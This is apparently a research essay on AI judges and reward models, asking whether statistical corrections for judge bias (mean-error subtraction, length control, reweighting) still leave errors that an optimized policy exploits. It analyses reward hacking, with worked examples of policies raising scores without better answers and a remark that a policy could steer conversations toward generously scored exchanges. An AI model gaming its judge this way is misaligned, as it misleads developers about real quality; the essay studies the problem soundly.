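# Does optimizing against a bias-corrected AI judge exploit the errors the correction leaves?

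## AI judges, their biases and the usual corrections

An AI judge is a model whose score stands in for the true quality of an answer. True quality is whatever the judge's users want to measure, such as the rating a careful human reader would give or whether a piece of code passes its tests. Human ratings are slow and expensive, so language model developers leave much of the grading to judges. The scores rank competing models on leaderboards and serve as a training signal for new ones. Judges have systematic errors, such as a tendency to overrate long answers, and the usual remedy is to correct the error on average over a fixed set of data. This correction can be exactly right on average but still leave large errors on single answers, some too high and some too low. A model that trains against the corrected score might then move toward the answers that the judge still overrates.

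AI judges come in two forms, which *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls generative and discriminative. A generative judge is a language model that reads a prompt with one or more answers and writes a verdict, often after some reasoning. A discriminative judge maps a prompt and an answer directly to a number. In training pipelines it is usually called a reward model, and it typically learns from pairs of answers in which a human has marked the better one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard method, which fits the scores so that the probability of a human preferring the first answer is a logistic function of the difference between the two scores. Because only the difference matters, a reward model's zero point is arbitrary.

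### From a score to a policy

The model that writes the answers is the policy, and its state before any optimization is the reference policy. The simplest way to use a judge on it is best-of-n, which draws n answers to a prompt from the reference policy and keeps the one the judge scores highest, without any training. As n grows, the chosen answer comes from further out in the upper tail of the judge's scores. Suppose 1% of the reference policy's answers to a prompt are of a kind that the judge scores above all others. Best-of-100 then returns that kind of answer about 63% of the time, because that is the probability that at least one appears among 100 draws.

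Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. Write x for a prompt, y for an answer, s(x, y) for the judge's score, π for the policy and π₀ for the reference policy. The standard objective is to choose π so as to maximize

mean of s(x, y) when π answers − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The second term penalizes moving away from the reference policy. KL divergence is the average of log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) over answers that π produces. It is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural, and it is zero only when the two policies agree. The coefficient β is the amount subtracted from the objective for each nat. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a constrained version of the problem, in which the developer caps the KL divergence and maximizes the score under that cap.

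The KL penalty keeps a policy's answers varied and limits how far it can exploit the reward model's errors. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, or on the few that tie for first place. This would happen even with a flawless judge, and would leave the language model with no variety. A reward model learns from answers much like those of the reference policy, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the penalty keeps the new policy close to them. Further away, maximizing the score can collapse the policy onto narrow answers that exploit the reward model's errors.

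The objective has an exact solution:

π_opt(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(s(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y | x) · exp(s(x, y)/β) over all answers to the prompt, which makes the probabilities add up to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof that rewrites the objective for a given prompt as β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt). The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, when π equals π_opt. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference policy as the prior and the exponentiated score as the evidence.

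The exponential makes the solution sensitive to β. Take two answers that the reference policy produces equally often and whose scores differ by one point. At β = 0.5, the optimum makes the higher-scoring answer e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the other. At β = 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰, about 22,000. Lowering β therefore raises the optimization pressure, much as raising n does in best-of-n. The two methods are closely related. Yang (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, proved that any method with a comparable trade-off between expected score and KL divergence ends up near the optimum of the KL-constrained problem. Actual training runs only approximate that optimum, so a run can go wrong because the score is bad or because the run poorly approximates the policy that the score implies.

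Rafailov and colleagues prove a lemma that two reward functions have the same optimal policy if they differ only by a function of the prompt. Adding such a function to the score multiplies the numerator and every term of Z(x) by the same factor, which cancels. Best-of-n selection is also unaffected, since adding the same amount to every candidate's score leaves the winner unchanged.

### The documented biases

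A judge is biased when something irrelevant to the task changes its verdict. Zhou and colleagues distinguish this from ordinary judging error, such as failing to notice that the square root of 36 is not 7. Their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, starts with pairs of answers that humans had ranked. To test for style biases, they rewrote each pair so that a superficial feature favored the worse answer, for example by making that answer longer or more confident in tone. They then took the pairs that a judge had ranked correctly before the change and counted how many it now got wrong.

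Length flipped 66% of those verdicts for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 31% for o4-mini and 11% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A confident tone flipped 35%, 10% and 6%. Position bias, the tendency to favour whichever answer comes first, flipped 53% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and about 10% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Reward models showed similar weaknesses. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the more robust ones, length flipped 16% of verdicts and attractive formatting 20%. Newer judges may well have lower rates. A more durable finding is that a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to how it handles answers altered in these ways. Two reward models with nearly the same accuracy on the unaltered pairs, 83.0% and 83.1%, had overall flip rates of 11% and 23%.

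The benchmark leaves out another well-known bias, the tendency of a language model to rate answers from its own model family above equally good answers from elsewhere.

Position bias depends on the order in which the judge sees the answers, so an evaluator can cancel it on average by randomizing that order. A policy can't bring the bias back by rewording its answers, but it can change their length, tone and formatting, which can also bias the judge.

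### Subtracting the mean error

The most general correction needs a modest number of answers that both humans and the judge have scored. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientific data of all kinds, from protein structures to satellite images, and Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, wrote it out for language-model judges. Let the judge score N answers that have no human labels, and let both the judge and humans score m others. With q(x, y) for true quality, the estimate of mean quality is

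(1/N) · Σ s(xᵢ, yᵢ) − (1/m) · Σ [s(xⱼ, yⱼ) − q(xⱼ, yⱼ)]

where i runs over the unlabelled answers and j over the labelled ones. To take invented numbers: the judge averages 7.4 on 10,000 unlabelled answers. On 200 labelled answers it averages 7.3 and the humans average 6.7. The mean error is 0.6, and the estimate comes out at 6.8.

If both sets of answers come from the same distribution, the first term has expected value E[s] and the second has expected value E[s] − E[q], so their difference has expected value E[q]. This holds even if the judge is poor. A poor judge only reduces precision, because the confidence interval widens as the judge's errors become more scattered. When the predictions are informative, the method can save many labels. To show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, Angelopoulos and colleagues needed 189 human labels with the method and 449 without it.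 Later versions multiply the judge's scores by a weight that shrinks toward zero when the judge provides little information. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight.

The labelled answers must also be ones the judge was not trained on. In *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) call it double-dipping to train and correct a judge with the same human labels. The judge will look more accurate on those labels than it is elsewhere, so the correction will be too small.

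So the method makes the mean of score minus quality zero over the labelled answers. Turning it into a corrected judge means subtracting the same 0.6 from every score. By the lemma above, this changes neither the optimal policy nor any best-of-n choice. The correction improves what an evaluator can report about a policy, but training against a judge with only this correction is equivalent to training against the original judge.

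### When the new answers differ from the labelled ones

The proof of unbiasedness leans on a shared distribution, and optimization changes the distribution. Call the prompts and answers on which people correct and test a judge the audit distribution, and those that arise when the optimized policy answers the policy-induced distribution. If the labels come from the audit distribution and the unlabelled answers from the new policy, the expected error of the estimate is

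mean of (s − q) on the new policy's answers − mean of (s − q) on the audit answers

The correction subtracts the judge's mean error on the old policy's answers from the new policy's score. If the judge overrates the new answers by more than the old ones, the corrected estimate is too high by the difference.

A correction measured on one model can be wrong for another even if the judge's behaviour does not change. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show this in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* for judges that mark answers as correct or incorrect. In their main simulation, the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. For a model that is right half the time, it therefore marks 60% of answers correct, an overestimate of ten percentage points. The overestimate is 20 points for a model that is right a quarter of the time and zero for one that is right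 three quarters of the time. Correcting the middle model's score by the weakest model's mean error gives 40%, and correcting it by the strongest model's gives 60%, when the true figure is 50%.

Lee and colleagues favour an older formula, which Rogan and Gladen devised for medical screening in 1978. It divides by the judge's error rates where the other method subtracts a mean:

(share marked correct + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

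Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. In the example, the formula gives (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 0.5, regardless of which model supplied the labels. The formula remains valid when a policy's accuracy changes, as long as the judge's two error rates stay the same. But Chen and colleagues show that its estimates have a larger variance than those of prediction-powered inference when accuracy does not change.

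A judge's error rates can differ between the models it grades, and a correction that assumes they are the same can rank the models wrongly. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two released models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Gemma was actually ahead by 4.8 percentage points. The Rogan–Gladen formula, with error rates shared between the models, put Gemma behind by 33.0 points with one judge and 21.8 with another, and the confidence intervals excluded zero. Both judges were much worse at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones than Qwen's. Prediction-powered estimates, which used human labels for each model's own answers, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 13 to 15 points, and most of their intervals missed the true value.

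Fiedler optimized neither model against a judge, but the two still differed enough to change the judge's error rates. A policy trained against a judge may change them too. If training favours wrong answers that the judge accepts, the judge's specificity falls and the condition behind the Rogan–Gladen formula no longer holds.

Angelopoulos and colleagues offer corrections for two kinds of shift. When the mix of true labels changes but the judge's error rates do not, they invert the table of error rates, which is the same idea as Rogan and Gladen's. When the mix of inputs changes but the quality of any given input does not, they weight each labelled example by how much more common it has become. The second case fits an optimized policy fairly well, because optimization changes how often an answer appears but not how good it is. The weights can be computed, since both policies assign a probability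 to any given answer. But if the new policy gives half its probability to a kind of answer that the reference policy produces once in a thousand times, a thousand labelled audit answers will contain about one example of that kind. That example will have a weight of 500, and the estimate will depend heavily on it. Song and colleagues regard the shared-distribution assumption as largely untestable in practice and advise researchers to defend it through study design. With judges, researchers can address the problem more directly by collecting fresh human labels on the new policy's answers, though this is expensive. Any protocol for calibrating and auditing a judge has to specify when to collect them.

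### Predicting the preference at equal length

Other corrections target a known feature. The best-known example comes from AlpacaEval, a leaderboard on which a GPT-4-based judge compares each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Its designers did not correct for length at first, because human annotators showed similar biases in the data they examined. Then people began optimizing models for the leaderboard. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) found that the baseline model's win rate rose from 22.9% when its prompt asked for concise answers to 64.3% when it asked for detailed ones.

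Their correction asks what the win rate would have been if both models' answers had had the same length. For each model they fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

P(judge prefers the model's answer) = logistic(model term + φ · tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction term)

The model term captures the general gap between the two models, and the instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. The hyperbolic tangent flattens the effect of very large differences in length. Once the coefficients are fitted, the correction deletes the length term, recomputes the probability for each instruction and averages the results. This narrowed the gap between win rates under different prompts, to 41.9% for concise and 51.6% for detailed. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard built on human votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Open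 models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback fell furthest in rank, which fits the suspicion that developers had been exploiting the length bias but does not prove it.

The correction sets to zero the fitted contribution of length to the judge's preferences, estimated from one model's answers to those 805 instructions. The fit uses no human labels. If the judge overrates some models for a reason unrelated to length, the correction keeps that error, and a constant answer that ignores the prompt can still score well despite it. Dubois and colleagues also foresaw an attack on the correction. A developer could cut off a model's answers on the instructions where it does badly. Because those losing answers would now be short, the regression would attribute the losses to length, and removing the length term would restore the lost points. They added a mild penalty on the length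 coefficient to prevent this.

### Fitted feature effects and fixed penalties

Length-controlled AlpacaEval gives one win rate per model, but training needs a score for each answer. The natural counterpart is to estimate how the judge's error depends on length and subtract that estimate from each score. With human labels, one fits a line a + b · length to the errors s − q on the audit data and uses s − a − b · length as the new score. Least squares guarantees that, on the data used for the fit, the remaining errors average zero and have no linear correlation with length.

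Subtracting the error predicted by a straight-line fit on length doesn't guarantee accurate scores at any particular length. Suppose the judge is accurate on answers of 100 and 200 words but overrates answers of 300 words by three points, and there are equally many answers of each length. The best-fitting line predicts errors of −0.5, 1 and 2.5 points. After the subtraction, the 100-word and 300-word answers are scored half a point too high, and the 200-word answers a full point too low. A more flexible curve would fix this example, but it would still describe only the average error across all the prompts and styles that share a length.

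Without human labels, a length correction can only regress the judge's score on length. The correction then removes everything in the score that correlates with length, including any real advantage longer answers have from covering more of the question.

A fixed length penalty is even cruder. It subtracts c points per word, with the same c for every prompt. This alone doesn't guarantee zero correlation between score and length, but a developer can tune c until the two are uncorrelated on some test set, and the penalty then does about what the fitted line does. Suppose a judge awards an undeserved 0.01 points per word on casual questions and nothing extra on requests for proofs, and the two kinds of prompt are equally common. A penalty of 0.005 points per word is right on average, but it leaves a 500-word answer to a casual question 2.5 points too high and a 500-word proof 2.5 points too low.

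| Correction | What it sets to zero | Over which data | Effect on the ranking of answers to one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting the mean error | Mean of score minus true quality | Human-labelled audit answers | None |
| Length-controlled AlpacaEval | Fitted length term in the judge's preferences | One model's answers to 805 instructions, without human labels | None directly, since it yields one win rate per model |
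| Subtracting a fitted length effect | Mean error, and its linear correlation with length | Human-labelled answers used for the fit | Changes it |
| Fixed length penalty | Nothing, unless someone tunes the rate | Whatever data served for the tuning | Changes it |

### The residual and the argument under test

What a correction leaves behind on a single answer is the residual:

e(x, y) = corrected score − true quality

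An answer with a positive residual is overrated. If a correction makes the residuals average zero over the audit distribution, some answers are still overrated unless every residual is zero. The average residual for a particular kind of prompt or answer is the conditional bias for that kind, and it can be large even when the overall average is zero.

For any policy, the mean corrected score equals mean true quality plus the mean residual. If training raises the mean score by two points, the gain may come from better answers, larger residuals or both, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. Reward models have an arbitrary zero point and scale, so one has to map their scores onto the scale of true quality before a residual means anything. Even then, only differences in residuals between answers to the same prompt affect optimization, because a residual common to all of those answers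 has no influence on the policy.

The argument that optimizing against a corrected judge exploits its remaining errors needs four premises.

1. *Residuals vary between answers to the same prompt.* If a correction removed every such difference, the judge would rank answers exactly as true quality does, and there would be nothing left to exploit.
2. *The policy can reach the overrated answers.* Best-of-n returns only what the reference policy happens to produce, and the KL-regularized optimum multiplies reference probabilities, so an answer that starts at zero stays there. An error on text that no policy would ever write is harmless. An error that rewards a confident tone is within easy reach.
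3. *Optimization raises their share.* The objective contains the score and nothing else about the judge. A high score can come from high quality, from a large residual or from both, and overrated answers gain ground only if their scores are high enough to beat the competition. A bad answer that the judge overrates by three points may still lose to a good one that it rates correctly.
4. *True quality suffers there.* Overrated answers are not always worse than the ones they displace. If an answer worth 8 with a score of 9 replaces an answer worth 6 with a score of 6, the mean residual goes up and so does quality. Harm requires that the residual carry an answer past a better one.

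## Bias that varies between prompts and answers

Optimization can exploit a corrected judge's remaining errors only if they differ between answers to the same prompt. Causal inference, the part of statistics that estimates the effect of changing one thing while holding the rest fixed, can measure such differences. It treats a feature of an answer, such as length, as the treatment and the judge's score as the outcome. Length can have no average effect on the scores because it raises some and lowers others, just as a drug can have no average effect because it helps half the patients and harms the other half.

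### Average and conditional effects

Write y(1) for a long version of an answer and y(0) for a short version that is otherwise identical. The average treatment effect of length on the score is

ATE = mean of [s(x, y(1)) − s(x, y(0))] over all prompts and answers

The conditional average treatment effect, or CATE, is the same mean taken over only one kind of prompt or answer, such as requests for proofs. The ATE is the average of the CATEs, weighted by how common each kind is, so the ATE can be zero even when the effect is +1 on casual questions and −1 on proofs.

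The bias from a feature such as length is its effect on the residual, which equals its effect on the score minus its effect on true quality. If the long version of an answer is one point better and the judge scores it one point higher, that difference is not bias. A judge can score both versions of thousands of answers cheaply, but measuring the effect on quality requires people to rate them.

### Measuring average effects with rewritten answers

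Comparing the scores of naturally long and short answers doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the two groups differ in other ways. If the long answers also contain fewer typos, any points the judge gave for spelling are counted as an effect of length. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to rewrite each answer, with an instruction to change only the feature being studied.

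The rewriter sometimes changes more than it was asked to. In one of the paper's examples, a reward model gave −7.6 to a movie review full of typos. GPT-4o then rewrote the review so that it no longer began with a vowel, which shouldn't affect the score, but the score rose to −5.6 because GPT-4o had also fixed the spelling. When GPT-4o rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites therefore gives the correct effect, zero, instead of the spurious two-point effect found by comparing the original with the first rewrite.

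RATE, short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators, therefore rewrites each answer twice. For a long answer, it takes the score of the version shortened and then lengthened again, and subtracts the score of the shortened version. For a short answer, it takes the score of the lengthened version and subtracts the score of the version lengthened and then shortened again. The average over the originally long answers estimates the effect on the treated, and the average over the originally short ones estimates the effect on the untreated. Averaging these two estimates, weighted by the number of long and short answers, gives the average treatment effect (ATE). The two estimates can differ substantially, so even this simple split can reveal an effect that depends on the kind of answer.

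Reber and colleagues prove that the estimates are unbiased under two assumptions. The rewriter's unwanted changes must follow the same distribution in both directions, and their effect on the score must add to the target feature's effect. The first assumption is less plausible for length, because once a rewriter has cut details from an answer, the shortened text doesn't indicate which ones to restore. The second assumption still allows the effect of length to vary with the prompt. The proof applies to each prompt and answer separately, so averaging the differences within a group estimates that group's CATE.

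Reber and colleagues tested RATE by adding typos to a growing share of the words in reviews that began with a vowel. The plain comparison and the single rewrite both gave increasingly negative estimates of the opening vowel's effect, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero. On several leading reward models, the plain comparison gave much larger effects of length than RATE did. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons. This claim concerns the average effect, though, and the effect could still be large on particular kinds of prompt. RATE also measures only the effect on the score, not whether the score matches true quality or how a policy trained on it would behave.

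### The noise in conditional effects

Splitting the data into groups makes each estimate noisier. Suppose the score differences between paired rewrites have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With 10,000 pairs, the ATE has a standard error of 0.015 points. If the evaluator splits the pairs into 100 equal groups, each CATE has a standard error of 0.15 points. Even if length had the same effect in every group, the largest of the 100 estimates would be about 0.4 points too high.

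Methods that predict individual effects from many characteristics often do badly. *Do Contemporary Causal Inference Models Capture Real-World Heterogeneity?* (2024) compared 16 of them on 43,200 variants of 12 datasets. In 62% of cases, the estimates had a larger mean squared error than predicting no effect for anyone. Where at least one estimate beat that prediction, 80% still did worse than predicting the same effect for everyone.

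Judges are easier to study than patients because an evaluator can have a judge score both versions of an answer, and can sample as many answers to a prompt as needed, while a doctor never sees how the same patient would have fared without the drug. But human ratings are scarce, and with few of them, a correction that varies by prompt may be less accurate than one average correction. The same problem limits the group-wise corrections that developers have proposed.

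### How judge bias varies in practice

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, measured how surface changes to an answer shift a judge's score on a scale from 1 to 10. They had Llama-3.1-8B score answers to questions from nine benchmarks, 500 from each, with and without the change. One change appended a sentence saying that the answer had been carefully revised. The rest of the answer was unchanged, so any rise in the score was undeserved. Scores rose by 0.41 points on GSM8K, which contains school arithmetic problems, and by 1.15 on GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions. The standard error was about 0.07 for each benchmark, so chance can't explain the difference between the two increases.

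The average rise over the nine benchmarks was 0.78. If a developer deducts 0.78 from the score of every answer that contains the sentence, those scores will still be 0.37 points too high on GPQA and will be 0.37 too low on GSM8K. Training a policy against the corrected score would therefore reward adding the sentence to science answers and leaving it out of arithmetic answers.

Some features raise scores on some tasks and lower them on others. Inserting an academic-style citation raised Llama's scores by 0.21 on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, and lowered them by 0.16 on SocialMaze, a social reasoning test. The average effect across nine benchmarks was only 0.02, but the effects varied about twice as much as sampling noise alone would produce, so the differences between benchmarks are probably real. Some of these differences may be deserved, since adding a citation can change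 how good an answer is. Naming a prestigious source, such as GPT-4, also raised scores on some benchmarks and lowered them on others, but that variation was about what noise would produce. The effects of slight lengthening ranged from 0.04 to 0.32 points and varied only a little more than noise would produce.

*Bias in the Loop* (2026) tested judges on software engineering tasks and found that biases typically had larger effects on hard instances. This may be because a judge relies more on irrelevant cues when it has weak evidence about which answer is right. The size and direction of the effects also depended on the bias and the task. *JudgeProfile* (2026) models how judges weigh the attributes of an answer, and raises the possibility that these weights change with the query. A single set of weights per judge can't represent such changes.

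Position bias varies in the same way, although a policy can't control where its answer is shown. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini preferred the answer shown first on 21 of 29 questions. *BayesJudge* (2026) found the opposite for the same model on SummEval, a set of summaries, where 273 of the 329 verdicts that showed position bias favored the answer shown second. The bias can also vary within one dataset without appearing in the average. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4.1-mini had no significant preference for either position overall, but it had a significant preference on 24 of the 29 questions.

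Differences between judges are larger still. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how often 21 judges chose the first answer. The least position-biased, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was within 0.2 percentage points of 50%, while the most biased, Qwen 3 8B, was 19 points off. Zhou and colleagues found that specific-sounding details, such as numbers and technical terms, flipped 1.4% of Kimi-K2-Instruct's previously correct verdicts in favor of the worse answer, and 75% of those of Auto-J-13B, a model trained specifically to judge. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *UDA* that judges also differ in whose answers they favor, including their own. A correction fitted to one judge is therefore a poor guide to another's errors.

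### A zero average effect that a policy can exploit

A small example shows how a policy gains from a bias that averages zero. Let L be the length of an answer in standard deviations from the reference policy's mean for that prompt, and suppose that L follows a bell curve. Length has nothing to do with true quality. After an average correction, the residual is

e = s · L

where the slope s (here a number, not the judge's score) is +0.5 on half the prompts and −0.5 on the rest. The average effect of length is zero, and so is the average residual on the reference policy's answers. Over the whole audit set, length and residual are uncorrelated.

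We now optimize against this score with a reward weight of 2. The reward weight, 1/β, multiplies the score in the exponent of the optimal policy. Under the reference policy, the probability of a length L is proportional to exp(−L²/2). On the first half of the prompts, the optimal policy multiplies this by exp(2 · 0.5 · L) = exp(L). The product is proportional to exp(−(L − 1)²/2), which is the same bell curve moved up by one standard deviation. On the second half, the factor is exp(−L), and the curve moves down by one standard deviation.

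| Prompts | Slope of the residual on length | Change in mean length, in standard deviations | Mean residual after optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | +0.5 | +1 | 0.5 |
| Second half | −0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| All | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The policy gains half a point on each half of the prompts without improving its answers. If the standard deviation of length is the same number of words on every prompt, the overall mean length doesn't change, so a developer who tracks only the mean would miss the problem. The variance of length over all prompts doubles, so a developer who checked it would see that something had changed.

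Best-of-n produces the same pattern. The highest-scoring of four answers is the longest on the first half of the prompts and the shortest on the second half. The largest of four draws from a bell curve averages 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so the mean residual is again about 0.5. The procedure doesn't need to identify the kind of prompt, because the judge's scores already reflect it.

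The correction may still have been worthwhile. Suppose the uncorrected judge had a slope of 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, and the correction subtracted the average slope of 0.5. Against the uncorrected judge, the same reward weight would lengthen answers on the first half by two standard deviations. The mean residual would be 2 there and 0 on the second half, or 1 overall. The correction halves this gain but also introduces an error on the second half, where the judge had been accurate. The remaining gain depends on the reward weight and on how much the residuals vary within each prompt.

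True quality stays the same in this example because length doesn't affect it. Quality would fall if, for example, users wanted short answers to the prompts on which the judge overrates long ones.

### Errors that depend only on the prompt

Suppose instead that the judge scores every answer to a casual question two points too high and every proof two points too low. These errors are four times the size of the slopes in the length example, and they also average zero. A policy gains nothing from them, because all answers to a prompt share the same error and the policy can't change the prompt. The mean residual therefore stays zero after optimization.

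A policy can exploit a judge's error only if the error varies with something the policy controls, so large differences in average error between tasks do not by themselves show that a policy can exploit the judge. In long conversations, the policy also influences later prompts, because they include its earlier answers. It could then steer the conversation toward the kind of exchange that the judge scores generously.

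### The winner's curse in treatment assignment

Researchers who assign treatments to people face the same problem. A hospital, retailer or charity has records of people's characteristics, the treatments they received and the outcomes. Analysts fit a model that predicts each person's outcome under any treatment, then choose the treatment with the best prediction for that person. Many also use these predictions to report how much the new assignment would help. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, call this model-based evaluation and show how it goes wrong.

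Let Q̂(x, t) be the predicted outcome of treatment t for a person with characteristics x, and Q(x, t) the true expected outcome. The prediction error is R(x, t) = Q̂(x, t) − Q(x, t). For any rule that assigns treatments,

expected model-based estimate = true value of the rule + mean of R over the treatments the rule chooses

This becomes the identity that a policy's mean score equals its mean quality plus its mean residual when prompts replace people, answers replace treatments, and the judge replaces the prediction model. The prediction model can be right on average over the treatments people received in the past and still be far too optimistic about the ones the rule chooses. The term "winner's curse" comes from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

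Bastani and colleagues construct a case in which an excellent fit leads to a worthless choice. The treatment is a dose t between 0 and 1. The true outcome rises linearly from 0 at a dose of 0 to a peak at t₀, then falls linearly back to 0 at a dose of 1. The past data cover all doses evenly and contain no noise. An analyst who fits a straight line through the origin by least squares gets a slope of (1 + t₀)/2 times the peak outcome.

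If the peak is at t₀ = 0.99 and the outcome there is 100, the fitted line has a slope of 99.5, explains 96% of the variation in outcomes and is on average only a quarter of a point too low. Its highest prediction is 99.5, at a dose of 1, where the true outcome is 0. Moving the peak closer to 1 can make the mean squared error arbitrarily small, but none of the predicted gain is real. Real outcomes seldom drop this sharply, but Bastani and colleagues reply that realistic problems have many more dimensions, and so many more rarely observed regions where a model can be badly wrong.

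A survey of ten years of the journal *Management Science* found 55 papers that estimated a model, optimized a decision with it and reported an improvement. Of these, 53 relied on model-based evaluation, and in 35 of the 53 the same fitted model both chose the decisions and evaluated them. The most common defense, in 25 papers, was the model's predictive accuracy, which the dose example shows is insufficient. The survey counts papers that use a vulnerable method, so it doesn't establish how many of the reported gains are wrong.

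### Refugees, locations and a gain of zero

Their larger test concerns the placement of refugees in American cities. Earlier studies had trained models to predict whether a given refugee would find work in a given location, assigned people accordingly and reported employment gains of 22% to 75%. Bastani and colleagues built a simulation that resembles this setting but makes improvement impossible. Each refugee's chance of employment is half a personal term plus half a location term:

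P(employed) = ½ · f(person) + ½ · g(location)

No location suits one person better than another. Since every location is filled to capacity, moving people around changes who gets the favorable locations but not the expected number employed.

Bastani and colleagues trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees and used them to assign 1,000 new ones to 43 locations. With gradient-boosted trees, the method of one of the original studies, the model-based evaluation reported gains of around 60%. A penalized regression and a family of random forests gave smaller but spurious gains. The models passed the usual checks of accuracy and calibration, but they had mistaken random variation for evidence that certain people do better in certain places, and the optimizer assigned people based on those mistakes. The simulation shows that the evaluation can report a large gain when there is none, though the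 researchers point out that it doesn't prove the real assignments ineffective.

### What sample splitting misses

The usual protection against the winner's curse is to choose the assignment with one part of the data and evaluate it with a model trained on another part. This works when the errors are pure noise, because the second model's noise is independent of the choice, but it fails when both models make the same systematic error. In the dose example, an analyst who used twice as much data to fit two separate models would get the same line both times.

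A flexible model has the same problem, because it needs regularization, a penalty that keeps it from fitting noise. Bastani and colleagues show this with an example in which refugees are assigned to one of two locations, A or B, based on one personal characteristic, x. The true outcome is b · x in both locations, but nearly all past refugees went to B, so it is hard to tell from the data whether x matters everywhere or only in B. A ridge penalty, which favors small coefficients, splits the effect between these two possibilities, and the model predicts only half the true effect in A. It therefore predicts that people with a negative x would do better in A, and it overestimates the average outcome of the resulting assignment by about 0.2 · b. A second sample of refugees, again mostly from B, leads to the same mistake.

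In the refugee simulation, retraining the models on resampled data, as another of the original studies had done, removed most of the random forests' bias. The boosted trees' bias shrank but was still large, and the regression's bias remained. By the same reasoning, a second AI judge trained in the same way as the first, on fresh labels from the same audit distribution, can overrate the same answers.

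### Correcting the error where the policy goes

Augmented inverse propensity weighting, or AIPW, estimates the prediction error on the treatments that the new rule chooses. It needs a record in which past assignment was random with known probabilities. Let gᵢ be the rule's choice for person i, aᵢ the treatment the person actually received, Yᵢ the outcome and pᵢ the probability of receiving aᵢ. The estimate is

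(1/N) · Σ [ Q̂(xᵢ, gᵢ) + 1(aᵢ = gᵢ) · (Yᵢ − Q̂(xᵢ, aᵢ)) / pᵢ ]

The indicator 1(aᵢ = gᵢ) is one if the person received what the rule would have chosen, and zero otherwise. A match has probability pᵢ, and dividing by pᵢ compensates for its rarity. The second term's expected value is therefore the true outcome minus the prediction for the rule's choice, so adding the prediction gives the true outcome in expectation. This holds only if the analyst chose the rule and fitted the model on other data.

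AIPW has the same structure as prediction-powered inference, with added weights that shift the measured error from the old distribution to the new one. In both methods, a bad model only makes the estimate noisier.

The correction increases variance because matches in rarely used locations get large weights. If a location received 2% of past refugees, each match there has a weight of 50. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), who include the researchers behind one of the original refugee studies, applied AIPW to the real data in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*. About 34% of the refugees had found work under the historical assignment. The original model-based estimate was a gain of 13.2 percentage points, while AIPW gave 9.6, with a 95% interval from −4.5 to 23.6. When they pooled the smallest locations, AIPW gave 14.6 points, with an interval from 1.4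 to 27.7, compared with the model's 12.5.

Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not drive the original result. Their estimates show no consistent overoptimism, though the intervals are too wide to exclude a fair amount of it. They suggest that regularization may have prevented overoptimism. If a model detects enough of the differences between locations to find a good assignment but understates their size, the true gain can exceed the predicted one. Optimizing against an imperfect model can therefore produce an estimate that is too high or too low, depending on whether the model exaggerates or understates the differences that the optimizer uses.

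### Why the weights fail on long text

For a language model, the treatment is a whole answer, and the weight is the new policy's probability of writing it divided by the old policy's. Each probability is a product of token probabilities, where tokens are the word pieces the model builds text from. If the new policy is only about 5% more likely than the old one to choose each token of some answer, then over 300 tokens the weight is roughly 1.05³⁰⁰, or more than two million. Almost all of the old policy's answers get almost no weight, and a few dominate the estimate.

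Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, derive a lower limit on the resulting error. Suppose a certain kind of answer makes up a share α of the new policy's output and a share β of the old one's (this β is not the KL coefficient). If σ is the noise in the quality labels for such answers, the standard error of a reweighted estimate from n old answers is at least

σ · α / √(β · n)

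In the earlier example, a kind of answer went from one in a thousand to half of the output. Labelling 1,000 old answers leaves a standard error of at least 0.5 · σ. With 1,000 labels on the new policy's answers, the same noise would contribute about 0.03 · σ.

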